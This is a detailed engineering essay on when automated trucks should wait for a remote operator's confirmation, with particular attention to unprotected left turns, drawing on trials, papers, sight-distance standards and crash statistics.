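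Engineers can reduce the risk of a truck acting on a wrong answer. Fairfield and colleagues mention sending a request to several remote operators at once, and a truck could require two matching answers before it makes a manoeuvre it can't undo. It could also compare the answer with its own estimate and repeat the request if they differ. Perception modification needs particular care because if an operator wrongly marks an obstacle as free space, the truck's final check will rely on that error.

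## Which manoeuvres should wait for a human?

A manoeuvre should wait for a human when the human is likely to notice something the truck has failed to detect and the truck can stay stopped safely until the human answers. Fewer manoeuvres meet both conditions than one might expect. Engineers also have to decide when the truck requests confirmation. They can fix decision points on the map, so that it sends a request each time it reaches a certain junction, rail crossing or site gate, or they can have it send one whenever its software is uncertain.

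### Points fixed on the map

The plan for a Danish trial of self-driving minibuses required an operator's confirmation at fixed points. Folketinget's *Forelæggelse af forsøg med selvkørende busser på Danmark Tekniske Universitets Campus* (2021), a transport ministry note to the Danish parliament, describes an 1,800-metre route on a university campus in Lyngby. The bus company Nobina marked the riskiest places on the route, where the main danger was a side collision with another motor vehicle. It programmed the buses to slow down as they approached these places, stop where they had to give way, and continue only after an operator on board had looked around and given the go-ahead.

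A fixed decision point works even when the software detects nothing wrong. The control room can also prepare for the request, and a regulator can compare the list of points with the road.

But fixed points require confirmation too often. The truck needs an answer on an empty road at three in the morning, just as it does in rush hour. This caused little trouble in Lyngby, because the operator was already on the bus and the bus drove at 12.5 km/h. It would be harder with a large fleet like Waymo's, which has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They could hardly answer at every junction. Fixed points also miss dangers that appear elsewhere, such as a van that broke down an hour ago just past the junction.

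### Requests triggered by uncertainty

If the truck requests help only when it is uncertain, operators get far fewer requests on a quiet road. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* calls help given at the vehicle's request "reactive". Its weakness is that no operator looks at the situation until the vehicle sends a request. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* lists as a pressing safety question what happens if the system fails to request help when it should.

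A common measure of uncertainty shows how that can happen. *Centaur* (2025), a study of planning software for cars, uses entropy, which is high when the software spreads its estimates over several plans and low when it strongly favours one. With five classes of plan, where $p_i$ is the probability the software gives to class $i$, the entropy is

$$U = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \ln p_i.$$

The maximum entropy is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, when all five classes are equally likely. *Centaur* treats anything above 0.8, about half the maximum, as a possible failure. If the software gives 70% to one class and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 1.03 and the truck would request human confirmation. But entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, not how likely the software is to be wrong. If the software instead gives 97% to one class, the entropy is about 0.18 and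 the truck would not request confirmation, even if the chosen plan would take it into the path of a motorcycle it has not detected.

Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but brings more requests. In *Centaur*'s tests, switching to a cautious fallback whenever uncertainty was high improved the safety scores but lowered the overall driving score, which fell further as the software identified more failures. *Centaur* concludes that the approach would probably rely too heavily on human intervention to be practical.

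High uncertainty is also often a false alarm. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments in a set of simulated car journeys. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, which is roughly when a request would be useful. The other 17 had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 scenes included a collision and nine more included unsafe behaviour, such as cutting off traffic or stopping for no reason, so an operator called to all 100 would have found nothing unsafe in 84. Engineers most need to know how many collisions happened when uncertainty was low, which this sample can't show.

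A trigger that works in one setting can also fail in another. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a trigger meant to act before an automated vehicle commits to an interaction with other traffic. On recorded city driving without conflicts, the first version gave about 1.5 false triggers a minute and an improved version about 0.34. On motorway recordings unlike the calibration data, the first version gave 25.4 a minute and the improved version 7.5. If each trigger sent a request to an operator, the improved version would produce about 20 needless requests an hour in the city and 450 on the motorway. The city figure is rough because it rests on only two triggers in under six minutes. The motorway figure matters more for truck developers, because most of their trucks drive on motorways.

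Uncertainty can also affect a whole fleet at once. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes request a "confirmation check". Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco power cut, and that the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed answers.

An engineer can combine the two methods by setting fixed confirmation points at the few places where a confident mistake would be worst and having the truck request confirmation elsewhere when it is uncertain. May Mobility's boundary of pre-approved behaviour suggests also requiring confirmation before the truck crosses a solid line, however confident it is. This works only if the truck has detected the line.

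### How the same button can lower or raise the risk

An operator's approval may let a truck do what it would have done anyway, or it may set a stationary truck in motion. The effect on risk differs so much that an engineer should calculate it separately for each case.

Take the check on a plan first. Let $p$ be the share of the truck's plans that are unsafe, $c$ the share of those that the operator catches, and $f$ the share of sound plans that the operator wrongly rejects. $H$ is the average harm when a truck carries out an unsafe movement, $R$ the harm from a needless refusal, such as a detour through a town, and $w$ the harm from making the truck and the traffic behind it wait for an answer. The check changes the expected harm per turn by

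$$\Delta_{\text{check}} = -p\,c\,H + (1-p)\,f\,R + w.$$

A negative result means the check makes the turn safer. The formula leaves out detours after correct refusals, which are rare. As long as the software stays the same, a check can only add caution, which has its own risks, since another driver may run into the back of a waiting truck.

In an invented example, a fleet plans 100,000 unprotected turns, 10 of which are unsafe. The operators catch 60% of the unsafe plans and wrongly reject 1% of the sound ones. They stop 6 unsafe turns, let 4 through and refuse about 1,000 sound ones, or about 167 for every unsafe turn stopped. Ignoring the waiting, the check is worthwhile if an unsafe turn does more than about 167 times the harm of a needless refusal, which seems likely when the unsafe turn could put a trailer in front of a coach. The waiting may be a bigger drawback than the needless refusals.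 If each answer takes 15 seconds, the trucks spend a total of about 417 hours at stop lines.

The check becomes less valuable as the software improves. If one plan in 100,000 were unsafe instead of ten, the operators would stop 0.6 unsafe turns on average and still refuse about 1,000 safe ones. The check also loses its value if the developer relies on it too much. An operator who catches 60% of unsafe plans lets 40% through, so if the developer accepts software that makes 2.5 times as many unsafe plans because a human is checking, the trucks will make as many unsafe turns as they did before the check was added.

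For a release from a stop, let $u$ be the share of requests in which moving off would be unsafe, $m$ the share of those that the operator wrongly approves, $a$ the share of all requests that the operator approves, and $S$ the harm from leaving the truck where it stands until a crew arrives. Compared with leaving every truck in place, the expected harm per request changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{release}} = u\,m\,H - a\,S.$$

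This time the operator's mistakes add unsafe movements. In a second illustrative example, operators receive 1,000 requests for release, of which 50 would be unsafe to grant. They approve all 950 safe requests and miss 2% of the unsafe ones, so 951 trucks start moving and one of them does so unsafely. Using operators reduces harm if that one movement is less than 951 times as harmful as leaving a truck standing. In a live motorway lane, leaving the truck could easily be the greater danger. In a lay-by, $S$ is close to zero, and the operator accepts some risk for the sake of the delivery.

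The operators in the second example have a miss rate of 2%, compared with 40% in the first. They still add one unsafe movement, while the operators in the first example remove six, because the trucks in the second example would otherwise not have moved. The truck's final check may prevent some of these unsafe movements, but only if it detects the danger.

A company therefore shouldn't set one accuracy target for both jobs. The screen should also show what the truck will do if the operator doesn't answer. Otherwise, an operator who has approved sound turns all morning may approve just as quickly when a truck has stopped for a good reason.

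### Four tests for a manoeuvre

The formulas suggest looking at what the operator knows and how old the answer is, because both affect $c$ and $m$. They also suggest looking at where the truck waits, which affects $w$ and $S$, and whether it can back out of a mistake, because $H$ is larger when it can't.

A manoeuvre should wait for a human only if the operator has a source of information besides the truck's own 3D model, such as raw video, a phone call to the site manager or an understanding of what a hand-painted sign means. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* gives the example of a vehicle that asks whether it is safe to run over an object on the road.

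Taken strictly, this test is too narrow, because a person and a machine can make different mistakes even with the same information. It is enough that the operator tends to be right when the truck is wrong. That is plausible for interpreting a police officer's gesture, but much less so for judging the speed of an approaching car, which the truck measures and the operator has to estimate from a picture.

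The truck also has to be able to propose a specific plan for the operator to approve. Koopman distinguishes a request to approve such a plan from "what do I do now?", which he treats as incident response. If the truck can't propose a plan, someone has to work out what it should do, and an approve button doesn't help with that.

**Does the fact the operator is confirming change more slowly than the answer takes to arrive?** A closed lane passes this test, but a gap in oncoming traffic usually fails it. Sometimes an outdated answer is dangerous in only one direction. If an operator confirms that a school bus has its stop signals on and the driver then switches them off, the truck just waits a little longer than necessary. If the operator reports that the signals are off and they come on a second later, the truck could drive past a child. The test should therefore be based on how quickly the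 fact could change in the dangerous direction, and the truck should keep watching for that change itself.

Whether a truck can wait safely can depend on where other vehicles are waiting. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some stationary robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others, so freeing one could require moving another first. A place that is safe for one truck may be unsafe for five. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which studies how private cars resume driving after a minimal risk condition, warns that the roadside may not have room for several fleet vehicles.

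A truck can sometimes wait for an operator without stopping. On a motorway, it can stay in its lane until the operator confirms a lane change, unless the lane is about to end. If it can't wait, it has to choose a manoeuvre without human input, as Bot Auto's one-minute standard requires in an emergency.

This test works differently for a truck that has already stopped because it can't go on. The truck has to wait even if the place is unsafe, and an unsafe place makes the operator's answer more urgent. *When Stopping Fails* reports that in many incidents with automated vehicles, police or other emergency workers had to come to the scene and either contact remote assistance or disable the vehicle by hand.

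**Is the manoeuvre impossible to undo?** Once a trailer is across the opposing lanes, the truck can only finish the turn or block the road. A truck that has started to change lanes can often return to its original lane. When a manoeuvre can be undone, the truck may be able to start without waiting for a human, as long as it watches for trouble and abandons the manoeuvre if needed.

This test works badly on its own. An emergency swerve can't be undone, but no operator could approve one in time. A truck may also need help with a manoeuvre it can easily undo, such as creeping past a badly parked van. The first three tests show whether a human can help, while the fourth shows how serious a mistake would be, and therefore whether it is worth delaying the truck to check a plan that looks sound.

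### The tests applied to six situations

The verdicts below are engineering judgements, not any company's policy. They assume a long articulated truck whose operator has live video.

| Situation | Does the human know more? | Does the fact last? | Can the truck wait? | Hard to undo? | Reasonable use of a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected turn | Sometimes, about the road beyond or a vehicle the truck has missed | Space for the trailer: usually. The gap: no | Yes, at the stop line | Yes | Approves the turn at selected junctions; the truck times it |
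| Lane change | Rarely in moving traffic | No | Usually, by keeping its lane | Only near the end | None for routine changes |
| Rail crossing | Sometimes, about a queue beyond it or a fault the railway has reported | A fault: yes. A queue: only briefly | Yes, well before the tracks | Yes | Confirms that the crossing is usable; never overrules its signals |
| Blocked lane | Often, about why it is blocked and for how long | Usually for minutes | Depends on where it stopped | Often, because of the trailer | Releases the truck along a proposed path |
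| School bus | Sometimes, if the truck can't identify the bus or its signals | Not reliably | Yes, behind or facing the bus | Yes | Can order a longer wait; cannot release the truck alone |
| Police officer's signal | Often | The officer's presence: yes. A single gesture: no | Usually, for a short time | Depends on the order | Interprets the order or speaks to the officer |

At an unprotected turn, the operator's answer amounts to "go when clear". If operators had to confirm every such turn, they would often just be confirming that the road is clear, so engineers would do better to require confirmation only at junctions where queues often form after the turn or where the truck has a poor view of the road beyond.

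Railway crossings have the strongest case for a fixed decision point. Most freight routes have few of them, the truck can stop well short, and a mistake may kill people on a train. Some questions can be settled before departure. For example, the route planner should check whether a low trailer will ground on a humped crossing, since that doesn't depend on the day's traffic.

The school bus is the most awkward case. A human may well recognise an unusual bus that the software doesn't, but a wrong answer can set the vehicle moving when the law requires it to stay stopped, as happened in Austin. The safer design lets the operator keep the truck waiting but requires confirmation from the truck's own sensors before it leaves.

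### A Norwegian bus that needs permission to change lanes

A bus in Stavanger, Norway, is the clearest reported case of an automated vehicle that must get permission for ordinary manoeuvres. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration has authorised the operators Vy and Kolumbus to run it on regular routes without a safety driver, according to Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*. Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega*, relaying the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in April 2026, reported its first passenger journey with nobody ready to take the wheel.

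According to Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, the bus needs the control centre's permission for manoeuvres such as changing lanes or passing other vehicles, because it must never put itself in a dangerous situation. Operators follow the bus through live cameras over a 5G network and help when it sends a request. A representative of the authorities stays on board to assist passengers and deal with unforeseen problems, but does not drive.

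The rule follows the type of manoeuvre, so it needs neither a list of junctions nor a measure of uncertainty, but how often it applies is less clear. Before the change, Computer Weekly's *Norway's autonomous bus moves into the fast lane* reported that the safety driver's remaining work included getting round unexpected obstacles and badly parked vehicles. The control centre may simply have taken over that job. But the National Center for Mobility Management's *An autonomous bus is introduced into regularly scheduled traffic in Norway* (2024) describes a route with lane changes in heavy traffic, and if the rule covers all of those, the operators must be busy. Teknisk Ukeblad gives no figures for requests or waiting times.

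The four tests support the narrower reading. A bus behind a stopped van can wait, and a person can often tell from the video whether the van is parked or queuing. In moving traffic, the operator would have to judge a gap that may close before the answer reaches the bus. The case is only partly comparable with freight, because the bus is eight metres long and has no trailer.

### Is a truck that must ask ready for the road?

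One can object that a truck that needs approval for every left turn isn't ready to make left turns. SAE's definition of remote assistance, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), supports the objection. It covers information or advice "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage", where ADS means automated driving system. If the truck can't manage unprotected turns, they don't belong in its operational design domain, and the developer should route the truck around them. If it can manage them, a request for approval isn't remote assistance under this definition.

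Smith, a law scholar, considers a robotaxi arguably Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane for help in a way a human driver would not. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, he would call it Level 4. Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggesting that whenever Waymo's cars request help, they arguably drop for a few tens of seconds to Level 2, at which a human must supervise the driving.

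*Automated vehicles* describes it as paradoxical to have humans make up for an automated system's gaps when developers built the system to remove human error. It argues that private automated cars should eventually operate without outside help, even when restarting after a minimal risk condition.

These arguments are partly about how to label a truck's level of automation. A truck that waits behind a stop line meets Smith's condition more easily than one that stops in a junction, but its level is a poor guide to how often it turns into another road user's path. For Koopman, the practical question is whether the vehicle and its remote assistant are safe enough together. He also expects remote decisions to remain a normal part of operations for the foreseeable future, so he is not arguing that a vehicle that requests remote help must stay off the road.

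The numbers from the illustrative check strengthen the objection. An operator who catches 60% of unsafe plans cuts the number of unsafe turns by a factor of 2.5. If the truck makes ten times as many unsafe turns as the public should accept without the check, it will still make four times as many as they should accept with it. Confirmation can help a truck that falls slightly short, or one that is probably good enough but whose developer can't yet prove it, though it isn't enough for a truck that is far from ready.

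That last case is the best argument for confirmation as a temporary stage. The developer puts the truck to work, keeps a human check on the riskiest manoeuvres and gathers evidence until it can drop the check. Waymo describes its confirmation protocols in similar terms, saying it introduced them "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". It is now refining them, with software that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

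How long the stage lasts depends on how rare an unsafe plan must be. If a fleet makes $n$ turns without an unsafe plan, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below $3/n$. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the fleet needs about 30,000 turns with no unsafe plan. Thirty trucks that each make 20 unprotected turns a day would make that many in 50 days. For 1 in a million, they would need 3 million turns, which would take nearly 14 years. Confirmed turns can therefore reveal a poor planner fairly quickly, but a developer who needs to show a very low rate will also need simulation and testing.

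Reviewers also have to find out which plans were unsafe, and they can't rely on the operators' answers to do so. In the example, operators rejected roughly 1,000 plans, of which only 6 were unsafe, and approved 4 unsafe ones. Reviewers would have to replay the rejected turns and look for near misses among the approved ones.

If the developer only needs evidence, a safety driver in the cab is a better choice than a remote approver. The developer could log the same plans, and the driver could brake in the middle of a turn, which a remote approver can't do. A confirmation stage is easier to defend once the developer would be willing to let the truck turn without approval and keeps the check as an extra safeguard. If the turn would be unacceptable without approval, the truck should take another route.

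### Rules for lifting the requirement

As of October 2026, no truck company or regulator appears to have published a rule for when a human no longer needs to confirm a particular manoeuvre. The closest published rules cover moving from one level of automation to the next.

In *Tilladelse til kørsel med selvkørende motorkøretøjer ved Slagelse Sygehus og Psykiatrisygehus Slagelse* (2019), the Danish Road Directorate (Vejdirektoratet) allowed a shuttle on a 770-metre hospital route to operate up to Level 3 with a driver on board. To move to Level 4, the company needed a new vehicle approval and a revised report on that specific change from an independent assessor. The directorate would then decide after involving the road traffic authority and the police. The Lyngby trial had much the same conditions.

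The assessor has to find that the trial stays within the normal traffic risk for that kind of transport. The permit doesn't set a required number of correct stops or a maximum error rate, and the Lyngby note doesn't state when its buses could leave a T-junction without the operator's go-ahead. An assessor could reasonably ask for such figures, but the company has no published target.

Norway's standard is similarly general. Statens vegvesen's *Veiledning til søker om utprøving av selvkjørende motorvogn*, the roads administration's guidance for applicants, requires road safety during a trial to be at least as good as it would be without the self-driving vehicle. Permits are temporary, and the authority can reconsider their conditions when deciding whether to extend them. In Stavanger, it agreed that the bus could run without a safety driver after tests of how the bus responded to pedestrians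 and obstacles. Teknisk Ukeblad mentions no plan to end the control centre's permissions.

Companies give even less guidance. Einride says in its safety case that it releases software in controlled steps and monitors the results, but it gives no threshold for any step. Waymo says it is changing its confirmation protocols to match its current scale. Scale is a good reason to make fewer requests, but it doesn't show that the cars now handle dark junctions well enough to need fewer.

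A usable rule would name the manoeuvre and the kind of junction, set a maximum rate of unsafe plans, and assign the review to someone other than the operators who answered the requests. It would also have to cover software updates, because 30,000 turns without a problem in one version are weak evidence about the next version if the developer has changed how it plans a turn.

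## What has to be judged before a truck turns across traffic?

A turn is unprotected when no signal phase holds back the traffic the turning vehicle has to cross. In countries that drive on the right, this is usually a left turn, and the truck needs a time gap long enough for its whole length to clear. A truck turning left off a main road crosses only the oncoming lanes, but one turning left out of a side road has to cross the traffic from its left and then join the traffic from its right, which may be doing 90 km/h.

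### What the length and weight of a truck change

Loaded trucks pull away slowly. *Two Phase Heavy Truck Acceleration Model* (Danaher, McDonough and Donaldson, 2019) pooled 268 acceleration tests and found that 12 seconds after starting from a stop, tractors with trailers were moving at about 15 mph on average, and tractors without trailers at 21 mph. A follow-up, *Acceleration of Left Turning Heavy Trucks* (Danaher, Donaldson and McDonough, 2020), used a drone to film 104 heavy trucks turning left at three junctions around Denver. The trucks rarely reached 15 mph inside the junction, whatever its size.

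These measurements allow a rough estimate of how long a turn takes. A fully loaded tractor-trailer with an automated gearbox gains speed at about 0.81 m/s² for the first four seconds and 0.43 m/s² after that. Suppose the truck is 21 metres long and waits with its front 5 metres short of two oncoming lanes, and that the front has to travel 15 metres to get beyond them. The rear is clear once the truck has moved 36 metres. After the first four seconds, the distance covered in metres is

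$$s(t) = 6.5 + 3.26\,(t-4) + 0.216\,(t-4)^2,$$

which reaches 36 at about 10.4 seconds. An empty trailer saves less than a second. In most of the filmed turns, though, the drivers eased off the accelerator after about four seconds, and a loaded truck that merely held its speed from then on would need about 13 seconds. A car 4.5 metres long, accelerating at 2 m/s², would clear the same lanes in 4.4 seconds.

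Much of the difference comes from the truck's own length, which accounts for 21 of the 36 metres. Longer formations do even worse. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021) calculated that two slow road-works trucks driving 100 feet apart, with the second one automated, would take between 10 and 31 seconds to clear a junction.

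The trailer also cuts the corner, because its rear wheels follow a tighter curve than the tractor's front wheels. Engineers call this off-tracking. If the tractor's front axle follows a circle of radius $R$, the tractor's wheelbase is $a$ and the distance from the coupling to the trailer's axles is $b$, the off-tracking in a sustained turn is roughly

$$R - \sqrt{R^2 - a^2 - b^2}.$$

With $a$ = 5.5 metres, $b$ = 12 metres and a radius of 24 metres, about the average at the two larger Denver junctions, the trailer ends up 4 metres inside the tractor's path. A quarter turn finishes before the trailer gets that far in, so 4 metres is an upper limit. The trailer can still cut in far enough to cross the spot where a driver is waiting to come out of the side road.

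An articulated truck's forward camera turns with the tractor, so halfway through a left turn it points down the side road, and oncoming cars appear only on a right-hand camera. The trailer also hides part of the view on the left. Drivers in the cab have blind spots too, and truck makers are adding sensors to help them. New Atlas' *Daimler's newest active safety tech helps big rigs avoid big crashes* describes a system planned for Freightliner trucks built from 2027 that can identify oncoming traffic in the truck's path when the driver signals a left turn.

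### Time gaps and sight distance

Road designers work with standard time gaps, which they use to decide how far a driver waiting at a junction must be able to see. TxDOT's *Intersection Sight Distance*, from the Texas transport department's design manual, gives one set for a left turn out of a side road and a much shorter set for a left turn off the main road. The manual draws on the policy of AASHTO, the association of American state highway departments. The sight distance is the speed of the main-road traffic multiplied by the time gap:

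$$d = v\,t_g.$$

A tractor-trailer that takes 11.5 seconds to turn out of a side road needs about 288 metres of visible road when traffic is approaching at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The last column of the table includes an additional 2-second delay.

| Manoeuvre from a stop | Vehicle | Time gap | Distance at 25 m/s | With 2 s of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of a side road | Car | 7.5 s | 188 m | 238 m |
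| | Single-unit truck | 9.5 s | 238 m | 288 m |
| | Tractor-trailer | 11.5 s | 288 m | 338 m |
| Left off the main road | Car | 5.5 s | 138 m | 188 m |
| | Single-unit truck | 6.5 s | 163 m | 213 m |
| | Tractor-trailer | 7.5 s | 188 m | 238 m |

The basic values assume a two-lane main road without a median and, for turns from a side road, a fairly level approach. A truck needs another 0.7 seconds for each extra lane it crosses. If the side road climbs at more than 3%, the designer adds 0.2 seconds for every percent of slope. A tractor-trailer turning left from a 4% climb onto a four-lane road needs 11.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 13 seconds, or 325 metres at the same speed.

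The University of Kentucky's road-design guidance lists the same gaps for turns out of a side road, measured from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next. Software that measures from front to front counts the time a vehicle takes to pass as time available for the turn.

These values can be shorter than the time a truck needs to clear the road, so an engineer shouldn't copy them into its software as clearance times. For a left turn off a main road across two oncoming lanes, TxDOT's rule gives 7.5 + 0.7 = 8.2 seconds, but the loaded truck in the estimate above needs at least 10.4. The values also rely partly on other drivers. According to TxDOT, the sight distance at a stop sign should let a driver go without forcing a main-road vehicle to stop, but that vehicle may still have to slow down. After 11.5 seconds, a loaded truck that has turned out of a side road is moving at only about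 6.5 m/s, and its trailer has barely entered the lane. A car that started 288 metres away and kept going at 25 m/s would reach the truck at about that moment.

Human drivers often accept less than the standard gap. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 left turns in which the median accepted gap was 6 seconds and 15% were 4.1 seconds or shorter. Oncoming drivers presumably helped by slowing down. In the paper's simulation, an automated car that turned into gaps of less than 5 seconds collided with oncoming traffic.

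Figures for cars don't apply to trucks. In *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) extracted nearly 7,000 real encounters between a left-turning vehicle and an oncoming one, and found that these differed significantly between heavy trucks and light vehicles. A developer who tests a truck's turns in simulation should therefore use encounters recorded from trucks.

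### What two seconds of delay do to the gap

If the operator's instruction is "go now", a car approaching at 25 m/s gets 50 metres closer during a 2-second delay before the truck moves. The tractor-trailer leaving a side road therefore needs about 338 metres of visible road instead of 288.

Those 50 metres can determine whether the truck can use a junction. Suppose a hilltop hides the main road beyond 300 metres. A truck that times its own turn can see just far enough to meet the design standard. If a remote operator chooses the moment, a car could be 320 metres away, hidden from the image the operator judges, and still be too close by the time the truck moved.

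Delay also makes the truck wait longer, because long gaps are rarer than short ones. If vehicles pass at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the share of gaps longer than $T$ seconds is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the average wait for one is

$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda T} - \lambda T - 1}{\lambda}.$$

On a road with 600 vehicles an hour, counting both directions, about 15% of gaps exceed 11.5 seconds, and a truck that needs a gap that long waits 23 seconds on average. If a two-second delay raises the gap it needs to 13.5 seconds, only 11% of gaps are long enough and the average wait rises by more than half, to 37 seconds. Real traffic tends to arrive in bunches, especially downstream of a traffic light, so an engineer would need counts from the junction.

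"Go when clear" removes most of the extra 50 metres, but it also removes the operator's judgement of the gap. The value of that judgement depends partly on what the cameras can show.

### How large is a car at 290 metres?

The answer is about 10 pixels wide, on an ordinary high-definition camera with a 60-degree field of view. For an object of width $w$ at distance $d$, a camera with $N$ pixels across and a horizontal field of view $\theta$ produces an image

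$$p = \frac{w\,N}{2\,d\,\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels wide. The table below applies this to a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and to a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide, assuming a perfect lens and clear air.

| Picture width | Field of view | Car at 290 m (width × height) | Motorcycle (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels | 120° | 3 × 3 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| 1,920 pixels | 60° | 10 × 9 pixels | 5 pixels |
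| 1,920 pixels | 30° | 22 × 19 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 3,840 pixels | 60° | 21 × 17 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 640 pixels | 60° | 3 × 3 pixels | 1.5 pixels |

Ten pixels may be enough for an operator to notice that something is there, but they give very little information about its speed. The image of a car approaching at 25 m/s grows from 10.3 to 11.3 pixels in one second. At 35 m/s, it would grow to 11.7. The operator would have to notice a difference of less than half a pixel to tell a car travelling at the speed limit from one well above it.

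Compression can remove what little detail there is. Common video formats divide the picture into blocks, often 16 pixels square, and save data by discarding fine detail within them. At 290 metres the whole car fits inside one block. Many formats also store colour at half the resolution in each direction, which leaves about 5 by 4 colour samples for the car, so a flashing turn signal could easily disappear. When the connection weakens and the system reduces the picture to 640 pixels across, the car is only 3 pixels wide, and an operator could mistake it for noise.

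A narrow-angle lens helps if it points the right way. At a side road the operator has to look along the main road in both directions, which takes at least two narrow-angle cameras as well as the wide-angle one that shows the junction. The truck can also select the distant stretch of road in the image and send only that part at full resolution. A crop of 480 by 270 pixels has a sixteenth as many pixels as a full high-definition frame.

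Another fix is for the truck's software to draw a box round each approaching vehicle and show its speed beside it. This helps with vehicles the software has detected. But if the confirmation is meant to catch a vehicle the software has missed, the operator still has to search for 10 unmarked pixels, and the boxes may draw attention away from them.

### What is left for the operator to confirm

Once the truck times the turn itself, the operator can concentrate on questions that don't depend on estimating a car's speed, such as who has the right of way. The software may have misread a temporary sign, or a road crew may have covered one of the signal heads, and a person can often work out from the video who is supposed to go.

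The operator also has to judge whether something hides part of the oncoming road. A van waiting opposite to make its own left turn can hide the lane beside it, where a motorcycle may be approaching. The operator sees through the truck's cameras, so the van blocks their view too. But a person can recognise that there is a lane nobody can see, and withhold approval until the van has gone. An approval can't make up for missing sight distance, so "I see nothing coming" should never count as an answer when part of the lane is out of view.

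The operator can also look for road users whose behaviour the software may not expect, such as a tractor towing an implement wide enough to take up part of the next lane, or an ambulance driving on the wrong side of the road.

The truck also needs room on the exit road. A 21-metre truck takes up about as much of a queue as three cars, and all of that space must lie beyond the junction, or the trailer will stick out into the lanes it has just crossed. Space that is free at the start may be gone 10 seconds later, so the truck should keep checking it until it commits to the turn. Meanwhile, the operator should judge whether the queue ahead is likely to move, which it may not if, for instance, a delivery van has parked in the lane.

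### Where stopping becomes worse than finishing

For the first few seconds of a turn, the truck can still change its mind. Take the loaded truck again, waiting 5 metres short of the oncoming lanes, and suppose it brakes at 3 m/s². It can stop without entering those lanes if it starts braking at a time $t$ after moving off that satisfies

$$0.407\,t^2 + \frac{(0.814\,t)^2}{2 \times 3} \le 5,$$

where the first term is the distance already covered and the second is the braking distance. The limit is 3.1 seconds, when the front has moved about 3.9 metres.

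A remote operator can hardly use those seconds. If 2 seconds pass between the camera capturing an image and the brakes being applied, the danger has to be visible within 1.1 seconds of the truck moving off. The truck's own system must therefore be responsible for abandoning the turn, even if the operator chose when to start it.

At the 3.1-second mark, the truck needs another 7.3 seconds to clear the road, and a car at 25 m/s covers about 180 metres in that time. The truck should stop while it still can if an oncoming car is closer than that, and commit to the turn if the road is clear for that distance plus a margin.

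Stopping becomes the worse choice gradually after 3.1 seconds. An oncoming driver can probably steer round a truck whose front bumper is half a metre over the line. But by 5 seconds the front has crossed the whole of the first lane, and a truck that stops there blocks it completely. From about that point the truck should finish the turn, braking only to avoid hitting something directly in its path and continuing as soon as the path is clear. Aurora's *Avoiding two consecutive collisions at an intersection* shows such a case, in which the company's system brakes halfway through a left turn because another driver makes a sudden illegal one. It is unclear from the description whether the system was driving a truck or a car.

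The waiting position affects all of these times. Waiting 5 metres further back gives the truck 1.3 more seconds in which it can abandon the turn, but the turn takes 0.8 seconds longer. Waiting further into the junction has the opposite effect, and a truck that creeps into the oncoming lane while waiting for an answer has no safe way to abandon the turn. A truck waiting at the stop line should keep its wheels straight so that a rear-end collision doesn't push it into oncoming traffic.

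### Crashes and test results

In the United States, fatal truck crashes involve left turns by the truck far more often than right turns. NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) covers two-vehicle fatal crashes in 2024 between a large truck and another type of vehicle. The truck was turning left in 8.4% of these crashes and right in 1.3%. In most of the left-turn cases (7.0% of all the crashes), the other vehicle was going straight. The other vehicle was turning left in 8.9% of all the crashes, so a truck going straight through a junction also has to watch for drivers who misjudge the gap in front of it.

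Trucks standing still in the road were involved in 6.3% of the crashes, so a truck isn't necessarily safe once it has stopped. Some had presumably stopped in ordinary queues, which makes the figure weak evidence about trucks stranded in mid-turn. In 15% of the crashes, the front of the other vehicle hit the side of the truck, as one would expect when a trailer lies across a lane, but the records don't show how many of these impacts happened during a turn.

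Right turns look more harmful when minor crashes are included. According to Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *Heavy Truck/Bus Involved Crashes*, 8.1% of the heavy trucks and buses in crashes in Michigan in 2023 were turning left and 7.0% were turning right. Of those in fatal crashes, nine were turning left and four were turning right, too few for a firm comparison.

Neither source includes the number of turns trucks make, so neither gives the risk of a single turn. The figures also don't separate turns with a green arrow from turns without one. They come from ordinary traffic, where almost all drivers are human, and an automated truck may well make different mistakes.

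Results for automated trucks would be more useful, but companies have published claims instead. In a 2022 presentation to Kansas legislators, Gatik, which runs automated box trucks on fixed delivery routes, listed unprotected left turns among the situations its system "safely navigates". Urtasun and Ron (2025), in *Waabi unlocks direct-to-customer model with surface street driving capabilities*, name "unprotected turns with poor visibility" as a challenge of local roads and say Waabi's truck software has all the features it needs to drive there. Neither company gives the number of turns, the gaps its trucks accepted or how often another driver had to brake.

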